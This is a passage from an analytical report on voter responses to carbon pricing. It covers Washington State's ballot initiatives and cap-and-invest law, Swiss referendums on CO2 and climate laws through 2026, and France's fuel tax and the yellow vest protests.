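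They then estimated how much this cost affected votes. If *s* is a precinct's yes share, its log-odds are ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which is zero when the precinct splits evenly and negative when it votes no. Among precincts alike in ideology, demographics and county, an extra 1,000 dollars of yearly cost lowered the log-odds by 1.15. Dividing a precinct's log-odds by this rate gives its voters' average willingness to pay for a year of the policy. This came to −347 dollars for I-732 and −247 dollars for I-1631, so on average voters would have paid to avoid either one.

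Excluding the 266 dollars of direct cost leaves about −80 dollars for I-732 and about +20 for I-1631. Those figures imply that I-732 would have won about 48 per cent of the vote and I-1631 about 51 per cent if they had cost nobody anything. Voters on average seem to have given no credit for the sales tax cut or the help for low earners, and almost none for the green projects. Anderson and colleagues suggest that voters didn't trust the state to return the money it collected. By contrast, an earlier survey by Kotchen, Turk and Leiserowitz put Americans' average willingness to pay for a national carbon tax at +177 dollars.

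The estimate for the rebates is weak because it is a remainder, which includes whatever else moved the average voter, such as caution about a new tax or the objections of the environmental groups. Someone who valued the sales tax cut at 150 dollars and the rest of I-732 at −230 dollars would also leave a remainder of −80 dollars. The votes are consistent with people ignoring the rebates, but don't prove that they did.

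Cost could lower average support enough to defeat the tax yet explain little of the difference between precincts, because it hardly varied from one precinct to another. Its standard deviation across precincts, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was 35 dollars, compared with 655 dollars for the effect of ideology in 2018. A charge of around 266 dollars lowered support by seven or eight points almost everywhere, so it does not explain why liberal and conservative precincts voted differently. The effect of ideology ranged from the equivalent of more than 1,000 dollars in favour of the tax in the most liberal precincts to more than 1,000 dollars against it in the most conservative. Its average effect is close to zero only because ideology was measured relative to the average precinct. In a more liberal electorate, the same 266 dollars might not have been enough to defeat the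 tax.

The cost estimate also assumes that the researchers accounted for any other reasons people with big houses and car commutes had to vote no. One of their results casts some doubt on this assumption. Precincts with many car commuters were less supportive than others, but those with hour-long drives were no more hostile than those with ten- or fifteen-minute drives. If fuel bills were the whole explanation, longer drives should have meant more opposition. Car commuting may partly reflect a way of life that people thought the tax was aimed at. In the abstract of the journal version, *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (2023), Anderson, Marinescu and Shor attributed average opposition only "partly" to expected energy costs.

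Evidence from California suggests that cost and ideology are harder to separate than the Washington figures imply. In 2018 Californians rejected Proposition 6, which would have repealed a recent rise in fuel taxes and vehicle fees. According to *Ideology, Incidence and the Political Economy of Fuel Taxes*, each extra 100 dollars of yearly cost per household raised support for repeal by 3 to 9 points. The Washington model implies just under 3 points for each 100 dollars per person. But in California the link between cost and votes was seven times as strong in the most conservative areas as in the most liberal ones. Conservatives apparently react much more strongly than liberals with the same fuel bill, perhaps because they, unlike liberals, already consider the tax illegitimate.

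### The 20-point campaign effect

The best-known estimate of the campaign effect for carbon taxes comes from a survey that Anderson and colleagues ran on 5 and 6 November 2018, the day before the I-1631 vote and the day of the vote. They recruited respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. Washington residents read a question based on the I-1631 ballot text and said how they expected to vote. Residents of other states read the same description and said how they would vote on such a measure in their own state.

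After allowing for ideology and demographics, support was 20 points lower in Washington. That gap could simply mean that Washingtonians are cooler towards environmental policy than they seem, so the researchers compared it with the gaps on 11 other questions, about matters such as oil drilling in the Arctic, renewable energy funding and the Kyoto climate treaty. On those, Washington was between 5 points less green and 8 points greener than other states. Economists call the full comparison a difference-in-differences:

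campaign effect = (support for I-1631 − support for another policy, in Washington) − (the same difference in other states)

The shortfall was between 15 and 25 points, depending on which of the 11 policies was used for comparison. The calculation was repeated for each of the other 49 states, as if that state had held the campaigns. No other state had as large a shortfall as Washington for any of the policies.

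The method rules out the explanation that Washington residents are less supportive of green policy in general, but a lot of uncertainty remains. The standard error is 5 points, so the true gap could be 10 points or 30. Washington has little more than 2 per cent of the country's population, so if the 2,815 respondents in the main calculation were distributed in proportion to population, only about 65 of them lived there. The researchers also had no measurement from before the campaigns, so they inferred a fall in support from one state at one time. Any other factor specific to Washington and carbon taxes could have produced the same result.

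A more serious problem is that the survey badly overestimated support for I-1631. Marinescu and colleagues report that, even after weighting to match the population, it predicted 66 per cent support in Washington, 23 points above the result. The same weighting predicted House of Representatives votes accurately, so an excess of Democrats in the sample does not fully explain the error. People who do paid tasks online seem to like carbon taxes more than other people of the same party, age and education do. This bias would cancel out of the estimated campaign effect if it were equal in every state, but it shows how much these respondents differed from the actual electorate.

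A conventional poll suggests that support fell by less than 20 points in the last month of the campaign. The Elway Poll asked 400 registered voters about I-1631 a month before the election and found 50 per cent in favour, 36 per cent against and 14 per cent undecided. The yes vote in November was about seven points lower. The full effect could still be 20 points, because the 2016 campaign and months of argument in 2018 came before the poll, but no one directly measured any earlier drop.

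The 20-point gap also combines several effects. Opponents could tell people that the "fee" was in effect a tax, and they put it at 2.3 billion dollars on their website. Voters who were unsure about the change may have preferred the status quo. The opponents also had more money. Anderson and colleagues cite research showing that California initiatives that start with 51 per cent support end with about 40 per cent when opponents spend twice as much as supporters. Marinescu and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether voters learned that they disliked the tax or fell for the advertising against it. Some of the gap may not come from campaigning, because Washingtonians were describing a vote they were about to cast, while everyone else was answering a hypothetical question.

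Anderson and colleagues also used the Washington results to forecast the vote in other states, assuming that similar people would vote alike after similar campaigns. I-1631 would have narrowly passed in Vermont, with 50.2 per cent, but Vermont doesn't have ballot initiatives. In Massachusetts, which does, it would have narrowly lost, with 49.1 per cent. I-732 would have done best in Hawaii, with 47.3 per cent. A national tax might fare differently. In *Why Carbon Taxes Are So Hard To Pass*, Gleckman quotes a Tax Policy Center colleague, Adele Morris, who thinks a federal tax could win over business by replacing regulations and would be a more credible way to fight climate change than a tax in one small state.

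### The legislature acts without a vote

The forecasts suggested that a carbon price had little chance in a referendum anywhere in the country. Marinescu and colleagues pointed out that liberal states under full Democratic control, including Washington, could pass one as ordinary legislation. But a carbon tax bill had failed in Washington's senate, and Bohnet, Carattini and Sen list it alongside the two defeated initiatives in *Carbon Pricing and Investors' Reactions*. Lawmakers then passed rules for particular industries, which prepared the way for a carbon price, according to Sightline, a think tank that wants the region to give up fossil fuels. Senator Reuven Carlyle, who chaired the environment committee, thought that a clean electricity mandate had convinced politicians that something bigger was possible.

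In 2021 the legislature passed the Climate Commitment Act, which set up an emissions trading system covering about three-quarters of the state's greenhouse gas emissions. It took effect in January 2023 and had raised more than 2 billion dollars by October 2024, according to Moore (2024). Supporters call the policy "cap-and-invest" because the state auctions permits to companies such as oil refineries and spends the proceeds on climate projects. *Voters upheld Washington's major climate law* (Pailthorp, 2024) lists electric buses and ferries, free public transport for everyone aged 18 or under, and help for tribal nations moving away from rising seas. Grist also lists help for families to install heat pumps. More than a third of the money must go to communities with heavy pollution, and a tenth to tribes.

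Drivers paid for much of this. Governor Jay Inslee had said the law would add "pennies" to a gallon of petrol, but Pailthorp reports estimates of 20 to 60 cents. Oil companies don't fully disclose their accounts, so analysts had to infer the figure, mainly by comparing prices with Oregon's. The cost had probably fallen by the 2024 vote. E&E News' *Battle over Washington's carbon market hinges on gasoline prices* reports that the repeal campaign put it at 50 cents and defenders at about 10, and that experts thought 10 was closer to the truth at that point.

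The 15-dollar starting rate in both initiatives would have added about 13 cents to a gallon, and the 25-dollar rate in I-732 about 22 cents. Washington's drivers had at times paid a higher charge than the ones they had voted down, so they can't have objected to a carbon price simply because they would never tolerate paying that much.

### Why the repeal failed

Brian Heywood, a hedge fund investor, led the drive to put the Act's repeal on the ballot. Initiative 2117 (I-2117) would have abolished the permit system and barred the state from adopting any other carbon tax or emissions trading system. Voters rejected it in November 2024. With 90 per cent of ballots counted, it was losing by 24 points, according to *One of Washington's Anti-Climate Initiatives, 2066, Eked Out a Victory* (Moore, 2024). Even some counties that Donald Trump won voted to keep the Act.

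Komanoff (2024), in *A Lesson for NYC's Congestion Pricing Came Last Week From Washington State*, describes this as voters embracing a policy they had twice rejected, but I-732 differed from the Act in almost every respect. I-1631 is a useful comparison because its design was close to the Act's. Both made large emitters and fuel suppliers formally liable, sent no bill to households, and spent the money on green projects. These shared features may have helped the Act, but they can't explain why it got about 62 per cent support when I-1631 got 43 per cent.

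The balance of campaign money did change. Opponents of I-1631 outspent its supporters by nearly two to one in 2018. In 2024 the campaign to save the Act raised more than $16 million, with Steve and Connie Ballmer and Bill Gates among its largest donors, while Heywood's group, Let's Go Washington, had about $9 million for four initiatives. The legislature had in effect split the industry that funded the 2018 opposition. BP, the largest donor against I-1631, now supported the law. Its government affairs manager told Pailthorp that helping to draft the Act had won the company large financial rewards for making its refinery more efficient. The state also gave BP some free permits at first.

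By 2024 the law's supporters could also point to existing benefits, such as free bus rides for teenagers, whereas in 2018 voters had to trust a future board to spend a new fee well. Moore thinks that voting to keep the Act felt like protecting benefits people already had, as loss aversion would predict, but Moore supported the law and offers no direct evidence of what voters felt. Voters who disliked the Act but wanted some carbon price may also have disliked the repeal measure's ban on replacing it.

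Heywood's group had another energy measure on the same ballot, which offers a partial check on these explanations. Initiative 2066 (I-2066) protected the use of natural gas and undid parts of the state's policy for moving buildings to electricity. It passed by about 3 points. Roughly 62 per cent of voters sided with climate campaigners on carbon trading, but a little under half did on gas. Since the same people voted on the same day, a shift in the state's politics can't explain the difference. As Moore describes it, the repeal side told people that the state was going to ban gas, and people who cooked or heated with gas could easily imagine losing it. The benefits of switching to electricity were still in the future. On I-2117, people could see the benefits, and the cost was an uncertain part of the petrol price.

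But campaign money could explain the split just as well. The campaign against I-2066 raised 301,645 dollars, less than 2 per cent of what the Act's defenders had, and about 200 organisations joined it, compared with nearly 600 for the Act. The Seattle Times endorsed I-2066 and opposed I-2117. Voters also rejected the group's other two initiatives, one by more than 20 points and the other by 10, so part of the Act's margin may have come from voters who disliked the whole package. Because the campaigns differed in so many ways, the vote on gas can't show how much of the Act's success came from money and how much from voters already knowing the law.

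The best evidence that living with the law mattered comes from *Experiencing Carbon Pricing* (Carattini, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025), which studied voting in small census areas. It found that support still followed party lines, but that experience of the policy had raised it everywhere. This is consistent with the earlier finding about ideology, because ideology can determine which precincts most favor a carbon price while something else raises or lowers support in all of them.

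They also surveyed voters and found that support had increased only for the cap-and-invest policy that Washingtonians had experienced. Support for carbon pricing and climate policy in general had not changed. Washingtonians had apparently grown used to one law without being persuaded of the idea behind it. If so, a government that hopes experience will win voters over must first get its policy past them, and success with one carbon price may do little to build support for the next. Proof that the law reduced emissions can't explain the increase, because in late 2024 it was still too early to know whether it had.

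The timing of the vote probably also helped the law survive. Companies had little reason to stock up on permits that voters might soon cancel, so the threat of repeal may have held down permit and petrol prices just when the repeal campaign needed them to be high. After the vote, the market recovered. Mulkern (2024), in *Consumer costs likely to rise as Washington carbon market rebounds*, reported in December that petrol and other prices could rise as a result, which Heywood said he had warned about. A vote in 2023, when drivers had just started paying and few projects had opened, would have been a harder test for the law.

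### The programme in 2026

In June 2026, Washington signed an agreement with California and Québec to run their carbon markets jointly from 2027, according to Seattle DJC's *Washington joins carbon market pact* (2026). Carbon pricing was facing new political pressure at the time (Von Kaenel, *Washington, California and Québec move to link carbon markets*, 2026). On 23 September, the Washington Governor's Office announced that Washington had finished changing its rules and that Newsom had authorised California to proceed (*Washington Governor Bob Ferguson and California Governor Gavin Newsom take next steps*, 2026). California's air regulator still had to complete a public rule-making process, and Québec was updating its regulations. BP had wanted the merger since at least 2024, because companies expect a larger market to lower the cost of complying.

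## Switzerland: a carbon law rejected and a climate law accepted

Washington's voters judged their state's carbon price after living with it for nearly two years, but Swiss voters can reject a law before it takes effect. Opponents of a new federal law have 100 days after its publication to collect 50,000 signatures. If they succeed, the law goes to a national vote, and if most voters reject it, the old law stays in force. Citizens can also propose a constitutional amendment, called a popular initiative, by collecting 100,000 signatures in 18 months. The amendment then needs a majority of both voters and cantons, the country's 26 states. But citizens cannot call a vote simply to repeal an ordinary law already in force, so a carbon charge that gets through its first 100 days is fairly safe.

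### Defeats in 2000 and 2015

Swiss voters rejected three energy taxes on a single day in September 2000. *Green Taxes in a Post-Paris World* (Carattini, Baranzini and colleagues, 2017) reports that a levy to subsidise renewable energy won 46.6 per cent of the vote, a revenue-neutral tax reform won 44.6 per cent, and the Solar Initiative, which reserved half its revenue for solar power, won 31.9 per cent. As in Washington, a plan to spend the revenue on green projects and a plan to return it finished only a few points apart.

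In a survey of 990 people after that vote, nearly every respondent expressed concern about unemployment, although none of them was out of work and the national rate was below 2 per cent. Carattini and colleagues call this an overreaction in a later review, but people can worry about unemployment without expecting to lose their own jobs.

In March 2015 the Green Liberal Party asked voters to abolish value-added tax (VAT) and tax non-renewable energy instead. Ninety-two per cent voted no, the highest rejection rate for a popular initiative since 1929. The design was partly to blame. The new tax had to raise as much as VAT, the government's main source of revenue, so its rate would have to rise as people saved energy. A figure of 5 francs for a litre of petrol, three times the price at the time, circulated during the campaign. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people would vote on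 a carbon tax of ordinary size.

To find out why people had voted no, Carattini and colleagues used VOX, the survey conducted after every federal vote. Voters rated arguments from 1 to 4, with 4 meaning full agreement. The threat to Swiss firms' competitiveness and the shrinking tax base both averaged 3.0, and the effect on the distribution of income averaged 2.9. The claim that the tax would encourage people to save energy averaged 2.7, and the promise that the overall tax burden would stay the same averaged 2.0. Most people would have preferred to spend the revenue on the environment.

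Around the same time, the researchers ran a choice experiment, a survey in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. They posted a fact sheet and choice cards to about 4,000 people and interviewed 1,200 by telephone. Each respondent voted in eight hypothetical ballots, choosing between two carbon taxes and no tax. The taxes ranged from 60 to 150 francs a tonne, and the revenue could pay for income tax cuts, VAT cuts, equal payments to everyone, help for poorer households or emission cuts abroad. Every card showed an economic model's predictions for fuel prices, emissions and the purchasing power of average and poor households.

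Support fell almost linearly as the tax rate rose. Equal payments, which earlier studies had mostly neglected, became one of the favourite options along with help for poorer households, and environmental spending lost its usual lead. Carattini and colleagues infer that people ask for green spending because they doubt that the tax itself will reduce emissions, and that they lose interest in such spending once they see figures showing that the tax will work.

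That inference goes further than the design allows. Everyone received the same information, so the researchers had no uninformed group for comparison and had to rely on the contrast with the VOX survey and earlier studies. The green option also meant buying emission cuts abroad, which may appeal to people less than insulation or railways at home. And no one disputed the model's figures, whereas opponents would in a real campaign.

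### June 2021: what the law would have cost

The next proposal was far more moderate. Parliament revised the CO2 Act to halve emissions from their 1990 level by 2030, and every large party except the right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP) recommended voting for it. *Die wichtigsten Massnahmen des revidierten CO2-Gesetzes*, a fact sheet from the federal environment office (BAFU), lists the main charges.

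| Charge | Old law | Revised law | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on heating fuels | At most 120 francs a tonne of CO2 | At most 210 francs | Two-thirds returned to residents and firms |
| Surcharge on petrol and diesel | At most 5 centimes a litre | At most 12 centimes | Fuel importers' climate projects |
| Levy on air tickets | None | 30 to 120 francs a passenger | More than half returned to residents and firms |

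The rest of the money from the two levies would have gone into a climate fund for purposes such as renovating buildings and charging electric cars. In 2021 the heating levy and the petrol surcharge were still well below their maximum rates. The heating levy was 96 francs, according to BAFU's *CO2-Abgabe und Flugticketabgabe*, and would rise only if emissions fell too slowly. The petrol surcharge was about 1.5 centimes.

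Another official fact sheet, kept in the Swissvotes database, estimates what a typical family of four would have paid by the end of the 2020s. The family has an oil boiler and a petrol car and takes one European flight a year. It would lose 164 francs a year on heating and 53 on petrol but gain 120 from the air ticket levy, because it would get back twice what it paid. Its net cost would be 97 francs a year, and if it gave up the flight, it would come out 23 francs ahead.

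The estimate is low because it compares the new maximum rates with the old maximum rates rather than the rates families were paying. Starting from the actual rates adds about 27 francs for petrol and 65 for heating, less any further rebate. Even so, the cost to this family would have been well under 20 francs a month.

### Why voters said no

On 13 June 2021, 51.59 per cent of voters rejected the law. Le News' *Swiss vote against further CO2 taxes* (2021) reported that only five cantons had a majority in favour. Support reached 66.64 per cent in the city canton of Basel, while opposition reached 65.48 per cent in largely rural Schwyz.

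The official explanation comes from *VOX-Analyse Juni 2021* (Golder, Mousson and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 3,057 eligible voters. Asked an open question about their reasons, 53 per cent of opponents gave an economic one. The most common was that the costs were out of proportion to the benefits (20 per cent), while 8 per cent mentioned the petrol price. Many opponents could give only one reason or none.

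They then asked about arguments from the campaign. Eighty-three per cent of no voters agreed that the law would make heating and driving more expensive and so weaken the middle class, especially in outlying regions. Seventy-five per cent agreed that Switzerland would achieve little by acting alone. That fits the free-riding explanation, but people can agree with an argument put to them without having voted because of it, and acting alone is not among the main reasons that people gave in their own words. Only 21 per cent of no voters accepted the supporters' argument that anyone who behaved in a climate-friendly way would gain from the rebates, and 65 per cent rejected it. Yet 46 per cent of no voters agreed that the country should act more decisively against climate change.

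Household income hardly predicted how people voted, although opponents cited costs. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the vote's association was 0.08 with household income and 0.5 with left-right political position. Support fell from 87 per cent on the far left to 16 per cent on the far right, and from 73 per cent among people with very high trust in climate research to 12 per cent among those with little. The pattern was similar in Washington's precincts, where cost was a common objection but ideology determined who acted on it.

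Although the business-friendly FDP and the Centre party both backed the law, only 37 per cent of FDP supporters and 47 per cent of Centre supporters voted yes. This counts against the idea that voters simply follow their party, but the law never had united support. The SVP and parts of business campaigned against it, and the western section of the climate strike movement helped to call the referendum because it thought the law too weak.

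### The farmers' turnout

Two popular initiatives against pesticides were on the same ballot. One would have banned synthetic pesticides, and the other would have denied subsidies to farms that used them. Both lost with about 39 per cent support, after drawing rural voters to the polls in unusual numbers. Golder and colleagues put turnout at 65 per cent in rural areas and 57 to 58 per cent elsewhere. Keller (2021) reports in *The CO2 law is also rejected because of the strong mobilisation* that the further a commune's turnout rose above its five-year average, the more clearly it rejected the CO2 law. Keller (2021) also reports, in *The young people in the supporting role*, that a vote against both farm initiatives was the best single predictor of a vote on the CO2 law. Rural voters in almost every age group rejected the law, including those in their twenties, 40 per cent of whom voted yes.

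The farm initiatives could have decided the result by drawing more people to vote. National turnout was 59.7 per cent, compared with an average of 43.7 per cent between 1991 and 2014. If the extra voters, 16 per cent of the electorate, split 56 to 44 against the law, the other voters were evenly divided. If the extra voters opposed it by a larger margin, most of the others supported it. But nobody knows how many of the extra voters came to vote on the pesticide initiatives, and the CO2 law was the most discussed item on the ballot. The University of St.Gallen's *Survey on the CO2 Act* (2021) also describes high initial support that disappeared during the campaign, and Keller saw a trend towards no in the polls before the vote.

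### June 2023: a target and subsidies

Two years later parliament tried a law without a new charge, the Climate and Innovation Act. It requires the country to reach net-zero emissions by 2050, which means emitting no more greenhouse gas than it removes. It offers 2 billion francs over ten years to replace oil, gas and electric heating, and 1.2 billion over six years to companies that adopt new technology. The SVP forced another referendum, but 59.1 per cent of voters approved the law on 18 June 2023.

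The obvious reading is that Swiss voters accept climate policy unless they can see what it costs them. Taxpayers were going to pay for the climate law's subsidies, but not through a visible charge on heating oil or petrol. Support differed by nearly 11 points between the two votes, as the traceable-cost explanation predicts.

Lower turnout in 2023 can't account for the whole gap between the two results. About 42 per cent of the electorate voted that year. If a group of that size had split the same way in 2021, more than three-quarters of the other voters would have had to vote no to bring the yes share down to 48.4 per cent. Even among rural voters in their sixties, a strongly hostile group, only 69 per cent voted no.

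The 2023 law differed from the 2021 law in more than its lack of a charge. Much of it consisted of targets, and it left the measures for reaching them to later legislation. It was also shorter and gave opponents fewer things to dislike. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up the price of imported oil and gas since the first vote, so supporters could present a new heating system as a way to stop depending on imported fuel. The climate activists who had opposed the 2021 law as too weak had less reason to fight a net-zero target. The two votes fit the claim that visible costs lose elections, but we can't tell from them how many of the 11 points came from the missing charge. A better test would have put the same target to voters on the same day, once with a levy and once with subsidies.

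### How the heating levy has lasted

The Swiss have paid a carbon tax on heating fuels since 2008, and it stayed in place when voters refused to raise its ceiling in 2021. Parliament had authorised the tax in a 1999 law that nobody challenged by referendum. It started at 12 francs a tonne, about 3 centimes on a litre of heating oil, and later rose without a new vote whenever emissions missed a target. The last increase came in 2022, only months after voters rejected the higher ceiling. Heating fuels had missed their interim target, so the tax rose from 96 francs to the legal maximum of 120, according to the Swiss government.

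Many people don't pay the levy or don't notice it. Four households in ten heat without oil or gas, so they pay nothing. Most Swiss households rent, and tenants usually pay for heating through their service charges, where the levy is harder to spot than a petrol price on a roadside sign. Drivers don't pay it because in 2005 the government accepted a small surcharge run by the oil industry instead of a levy on petrol. Firms in some industries could avoid it by committing to cut their emissions.

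The carbon levy has probably lasted because it started low, did not apply to motor fuel, and opponents never had a convenient moment to call a vote on it. No study has separated these causes. Gratitude for the rebate is unlikely to explain the levy's survival, since the money, about 87 francs per person according to the University of St.Gallen (2021), arrives as a barely visible deduction from health insurance premiums.

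The government drew a similar lesson, and the bill it put forward after the defeat kept the ceiling at 120 francs. The first draft, BAFU's *Revision des CO2-Gesetzes* (2021), also proposed setting aside more of the revenue for climate spending until 2030, and so returning less. Parliament passed the revised law in March 2024, and this time nobody forced a vote.

### Later votes: is any climate spending acceptable?

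If voters object only to visible charges, they should approve other climate measures fairly consistently. They haven't.

| Vote | Proposal | Origin | Who would pay | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | CO2 Act | Parliament | Users of heating fuel, petrol and flights | 48% |
| June 2023 | Climate and Innovation Act | Parliament | General budget | 59% |
| June 2024 | Electricity Act, to expand renewable power | Parliament | Electricity users, through an existing surcharge | 69% |
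| February 2025 | Economy to stay within environmental limits | Initiative | Not specified | 30% |
| November 2025 | Inheritance tax to fund climate policy | Initiative | Heirs to fortunes above 50 million francs | 22% |
| March 2026 | Climate fund | Initiative | General budget, with borrowing allowed | 29% |

The inheritance tax result is the hardest to explain by self-interest. The tax had the least support, even though almost nobody would have paid it. Opponents warned that rich people would leave and everyone else would have to make up the lost revenue, so some voters may have expected to pay indirectly.

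The climate fund is a closer comparison with the 2023 law, because it too would have paid for climate investment without a charge on fuel. But the Social Democrats and Greens wanted the government to pay in 0.5 to 1 per cent of national output every year, or roughly 4 to 8 billion francs. A single year's payment would have exceeded all the spending in the 2023 law. In slides for the campaign NEIN zum Klima-Schuldenfonds, opponents still made the cost visible by calling it a "debt fund" and warning of massive tax rises. No canton voted yes, according to Bluewin's *Climate fund initiative receives clear rebuff* (2026).

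In the official survey after that vote, gfs.bern's *Zusammenfassung der VOX-Analyse März 2026* (2026), the main objections were economic worries and a belief that existing climate policy was enough. According to easyvote's *Klimafonds-Initiative*, the government already had about 2 billion francs a year for climate protection and the energy system. The measures voters had accepted earlier therefore gave them a reason to reject further ones.

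Every success in the table came from parliament and every initiative failed, which weakens the table as a test. Initiatives usually fail, and only 14 of the 113 put to a vote this century succeeded (Rinscheid 2026, *After the rejection of the climate fund*). Parliament's bills already include compromises and have party support, so a proposal's origin could explain its result as much as its cost does. Among parliament's three laws, the two without a new charge passed and the one with higher charges failed. Three votes are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that the Swiss will accept climate spending when it is modest and its cost is hard to trace.

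The same reluctance appears outside climate policy. In March 2024 voters approved an extra monthly pension payment without settling how to fund it, and in November 2026 they rejected a tax rise for pensions, according to Le News' *Swiss voters reject pension tax rise and back easing of arms export* (2026). However, they had accepted higher VAT for pensions in 2022.

Swiss voters will also defend a visible charge they already pay. On the day they rejected the climate fund, 61.9 per cent voted against cutting the annual broadcasting fee to 200 francs, although every household gets a bill for it and most would have saved more than 100 francs. gfs.bern found that the deciding argument was solidarity with the country's smaller language regions, which many people who did not vote no also accepted.

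## France: the fuel tax and the yellow vests

Parliament adopted France's carbon tax in the budget for 2014, without a popular vote, and raised the rate every year until 2018. Drivers hardly noticed while oil was cheap. In November 2018 about 300,000 people blocked roads across the country, and within three weeks the government dropped the next increase. The protesters, known as the yellow vests (*gilets jaunes*), wore the high-visibility vests that French drivers must keep in their cars.

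### A carbon tax inside the fuel duty

The French carbon tax is not a separate tax in law. The Constitutional Council struck down a carbon tax in 2000 and another, of 17 euros a tonne, in 2009, because both exempted so many emitters that they treated taxpayers unequally. *La composante carbone en France* (Rogissart, Postic and Grimault, 2018) explains that the government avoided this problem by making the charge a "carbon component" of existing duties on motor fuel, gas and coal. This allowed it to keep the exemptions. By 2018 hauliers got back 27 per cent of the duty on their diesel and taxi drivers nearly half, while airlines paid no duty on their fuel.

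In 2014 the rate was 7 euros a tonne, and a cut in the rest of the duty cancelled out its effect on motor fuel, according to the tax website LégiFiscal. The rate then rose to 14.5 euros in 2015 and 22 euros in 2016, while oil prices were falling. Rogissart and colleagues report that the tax added 83 euros a year to the average household's energy bill, but lower market prices cut it by 450 euros between 2013 and 2016. Fuel duty had also risen by less than inflation from 1998 to 2014, according to Fipeco, a website on public finances.

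Parliament had meanwhile planned for a tax of 56 euros a tonne in 2020 and 100 in 2030. *Amendement n° I-CD14*, by the MPs Caullet and Chanteguet, set the intermediate rates at 30.5 euros for 2017, 39 for 2018 and 47.5 for 2019. After Emmanuel Macron became president in 2017, the new government scheduled steeper increases, to 44.6 euros in 2018, 65.4 in 2020 and 86.2 in 2022. The tax therefore rose by 14.1 euros a tonne in January 2018 instead of 8.5, and this time oil prices were rising too.

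### Why diesel cost more in 2018

A second policy, unrelated to CO2, raised the duty on diesel. France had long taxed diesel less than petrol, and Macron had promised to end the difference within five years to reduce fine-particle pollution. The increase affected most drivers, since diesel still made up nearly 80 per cent of road fuel sales.

The MP Vincent Descoeur said in a parliamentary question, *Hausse des taxes sur les carburants*, that taxes rose in early 2018 by 7.6 cents a litre on diesel and 3.9 cents on petrol, and that diesel had become 21 per cent more expensive in a year. The carbon tax increase of 14.1 euros a tonne adds 3.9 cents to a litre of petrol including VAT, which accounts for the whole petrol increase. It adds about 4.5 cents to a litre of diesel, which emits more CO2, so the other 3.1 cents came from aligning the diesel tax with the petrol tax. If a litre of diesel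 had cost about 1.25 euros a year earlier, the 21 per cent rise was roughly 26 cents.

| Cause of the rise in diesel prices | Cents a litre | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | 4.5 | 17% |
| Alignment with petrol duty | 3.1 | 12% |
| Oil price and other costs, with VAT | 18.6 | 71% |

The Ministère de la Transition écologique's statistical report *Les ventes de produits pétroliers en 2018* supports the ranking, attributing most of that year's rise in fuel prices to the price of oil and a smaller part to tax.

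Drivers who blamed the carbon tax for the price they were paying were therefore mostly wrong, but they had more reason to worry about the next four years. Descoeur put the planned tax rises by 2022 at 30.5 cents a litre for diesel, so about 23 cents were still to come. Unlike the future price of oil, these rises were already set in law. Around two-fifths of the 30.5 cents came from the alignment, although the government presented the whole increase as climate policy, or at least as green policy. The public transport users' federation FNAUT (2018) noted that an hour's work at the minimum wage paid for 57 per cent more kilometres in a diesel car than 50 years earlier, but people filling their tanks were more likely to compare the price with last year's.

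### From a petition to a retreat

The timeline comes mainly from *Les déterminants de la mobilisation des Gilets jaunes* (Boyer, Delemotte and colleagues, 2020). On 29 May 2018 Priscillia Ludosky, who ran a small business selling organic products, started an online petition for lower fuel prices that eventually gathered more than a million signatures. On 1 July the government lowered the speed limit on secondary roads from 90 to 80 kilometres an hour, after drivers' groups had organised more than 250 protests against the plan. The pollster Ifop (2018) found that some of the same groups later turned against the fuel tax, using similar arguments.

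On 10 October Éric Drouet and Bruno Lefevre called on Facebook for a national blockade over fuel prices. In a video eight days later, Jacline Mouraud also attacked road tolls and speed cameras. By the evening of 16 November, a website listed 788 planned blockades, many at roundabouts. The Interior Ministry counted about 300,000 protesters the next day, the movement's peak. A police association put the number above a million.

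Political parties and trade unions joined the yellow vests late. This is evidence against organised opposition as the main cause of the protests, at least the industry-funded kind seen in Washington State and Australia. Facebook removed much of the difficulty that Olson saw in organising large groups.

Violence peaked around the Arc de Triomphe in Paris on 1 December. On 4 December Prime Minister Édouard Philippe suspended the January 2019 increase for six months, saying that "no tax is worth putting in danger the unity of the nation." The next day the government cancelled the increase for 2019. Douenne and Fabre date the abandonment to November, but the protests began that month and the government had not yet given way.

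On 10 December Macron announced a package worth 10 billion euros, including extra income for low-paid workers, tax-free overtime and relief for many pensioners. He did not restore the old wealth tax. The government then held a national consultation, the *Grand débat*, and later convened a citizens' assembly on climate policy.

The carbon tax survived, but the protests froze it at 44.6 euros a tonne, about half the level planned for 2022. It was still at that rate in May 2022, according to Alternatives Economiques (2022), and Transport & Environment gives the same rate in its comparison with German prices for 2026. Inflation has reduced the tax's real value since the freeze.

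### Who the yellow vests were

CREDOC, a French research centre that studies living conditions, reports in *Gilets jaunes, un précipité des valeurs de notre société* (2019) that 6 per cent of the population called themselves yellow vests, another 33 per cent supported the movement and 17 per cent sympathised with it. Ifop (2019) found that manual and clerical workers were much more likely to identify as yellow vests, from 16 per cent of those who did not find their jobs physically hard to 35 per cent of those most exposed to strain and nuisances. Even allowing for the different groups surveyed, many of the people who called themselves yellow vests can't have been active protesters. Surveys of "yellow vests" may therefore describe active protesters, people who agreed with them, or both.

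The surveys all show that the movement drew on people with modest incomes. In CREDOC's survey, 70 per cent of yellow vests had below-median incomes and 65 per cent were in work. Researchers in Grenoble classed 74 per cent of the yellow vests they surveyed as living in precarious circumstances (La Vie des idées, 2019). Most, however, were not among the very poorest. In a later summary of the research, CREDOC describes them as disproportionately lower-middle-class and working, mostly in the private sector.

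Boyer and colleagues compared the planned blockades and 1,548 Facebook groups with the characteristics of each area. The groups had 4.3 million members in total, though some people may be counted more than once. The best predictor was the density of roads affected by the new speed limit. Across 89 departments (France's main administrative districts), those where this density was one standard deviation higher had, on average, 0.3 standard deviations more group members per square kilometre. Across smaller employment zones, a higher density of these roads also predicted more blockades. Longer commutes and greater wage inequality predicted Facebook membership but not blockades.

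Neither unemployment nor the share of diesel cars predicted mobilisation once the researchers accounted for the other factors. If the duty on diesel had been the decisive grievance, areas with more diesel cars should have mobilised more strongly. However, an area's average is weak evidence of who protested there, and some of the results disappear when Boyer and colleagues count protesters per inhabitant instead of per square kilometre. Still, the speed limit, which slowed drivers without raising any tax on carbon, predicted protest better than the share of diesel cars did.

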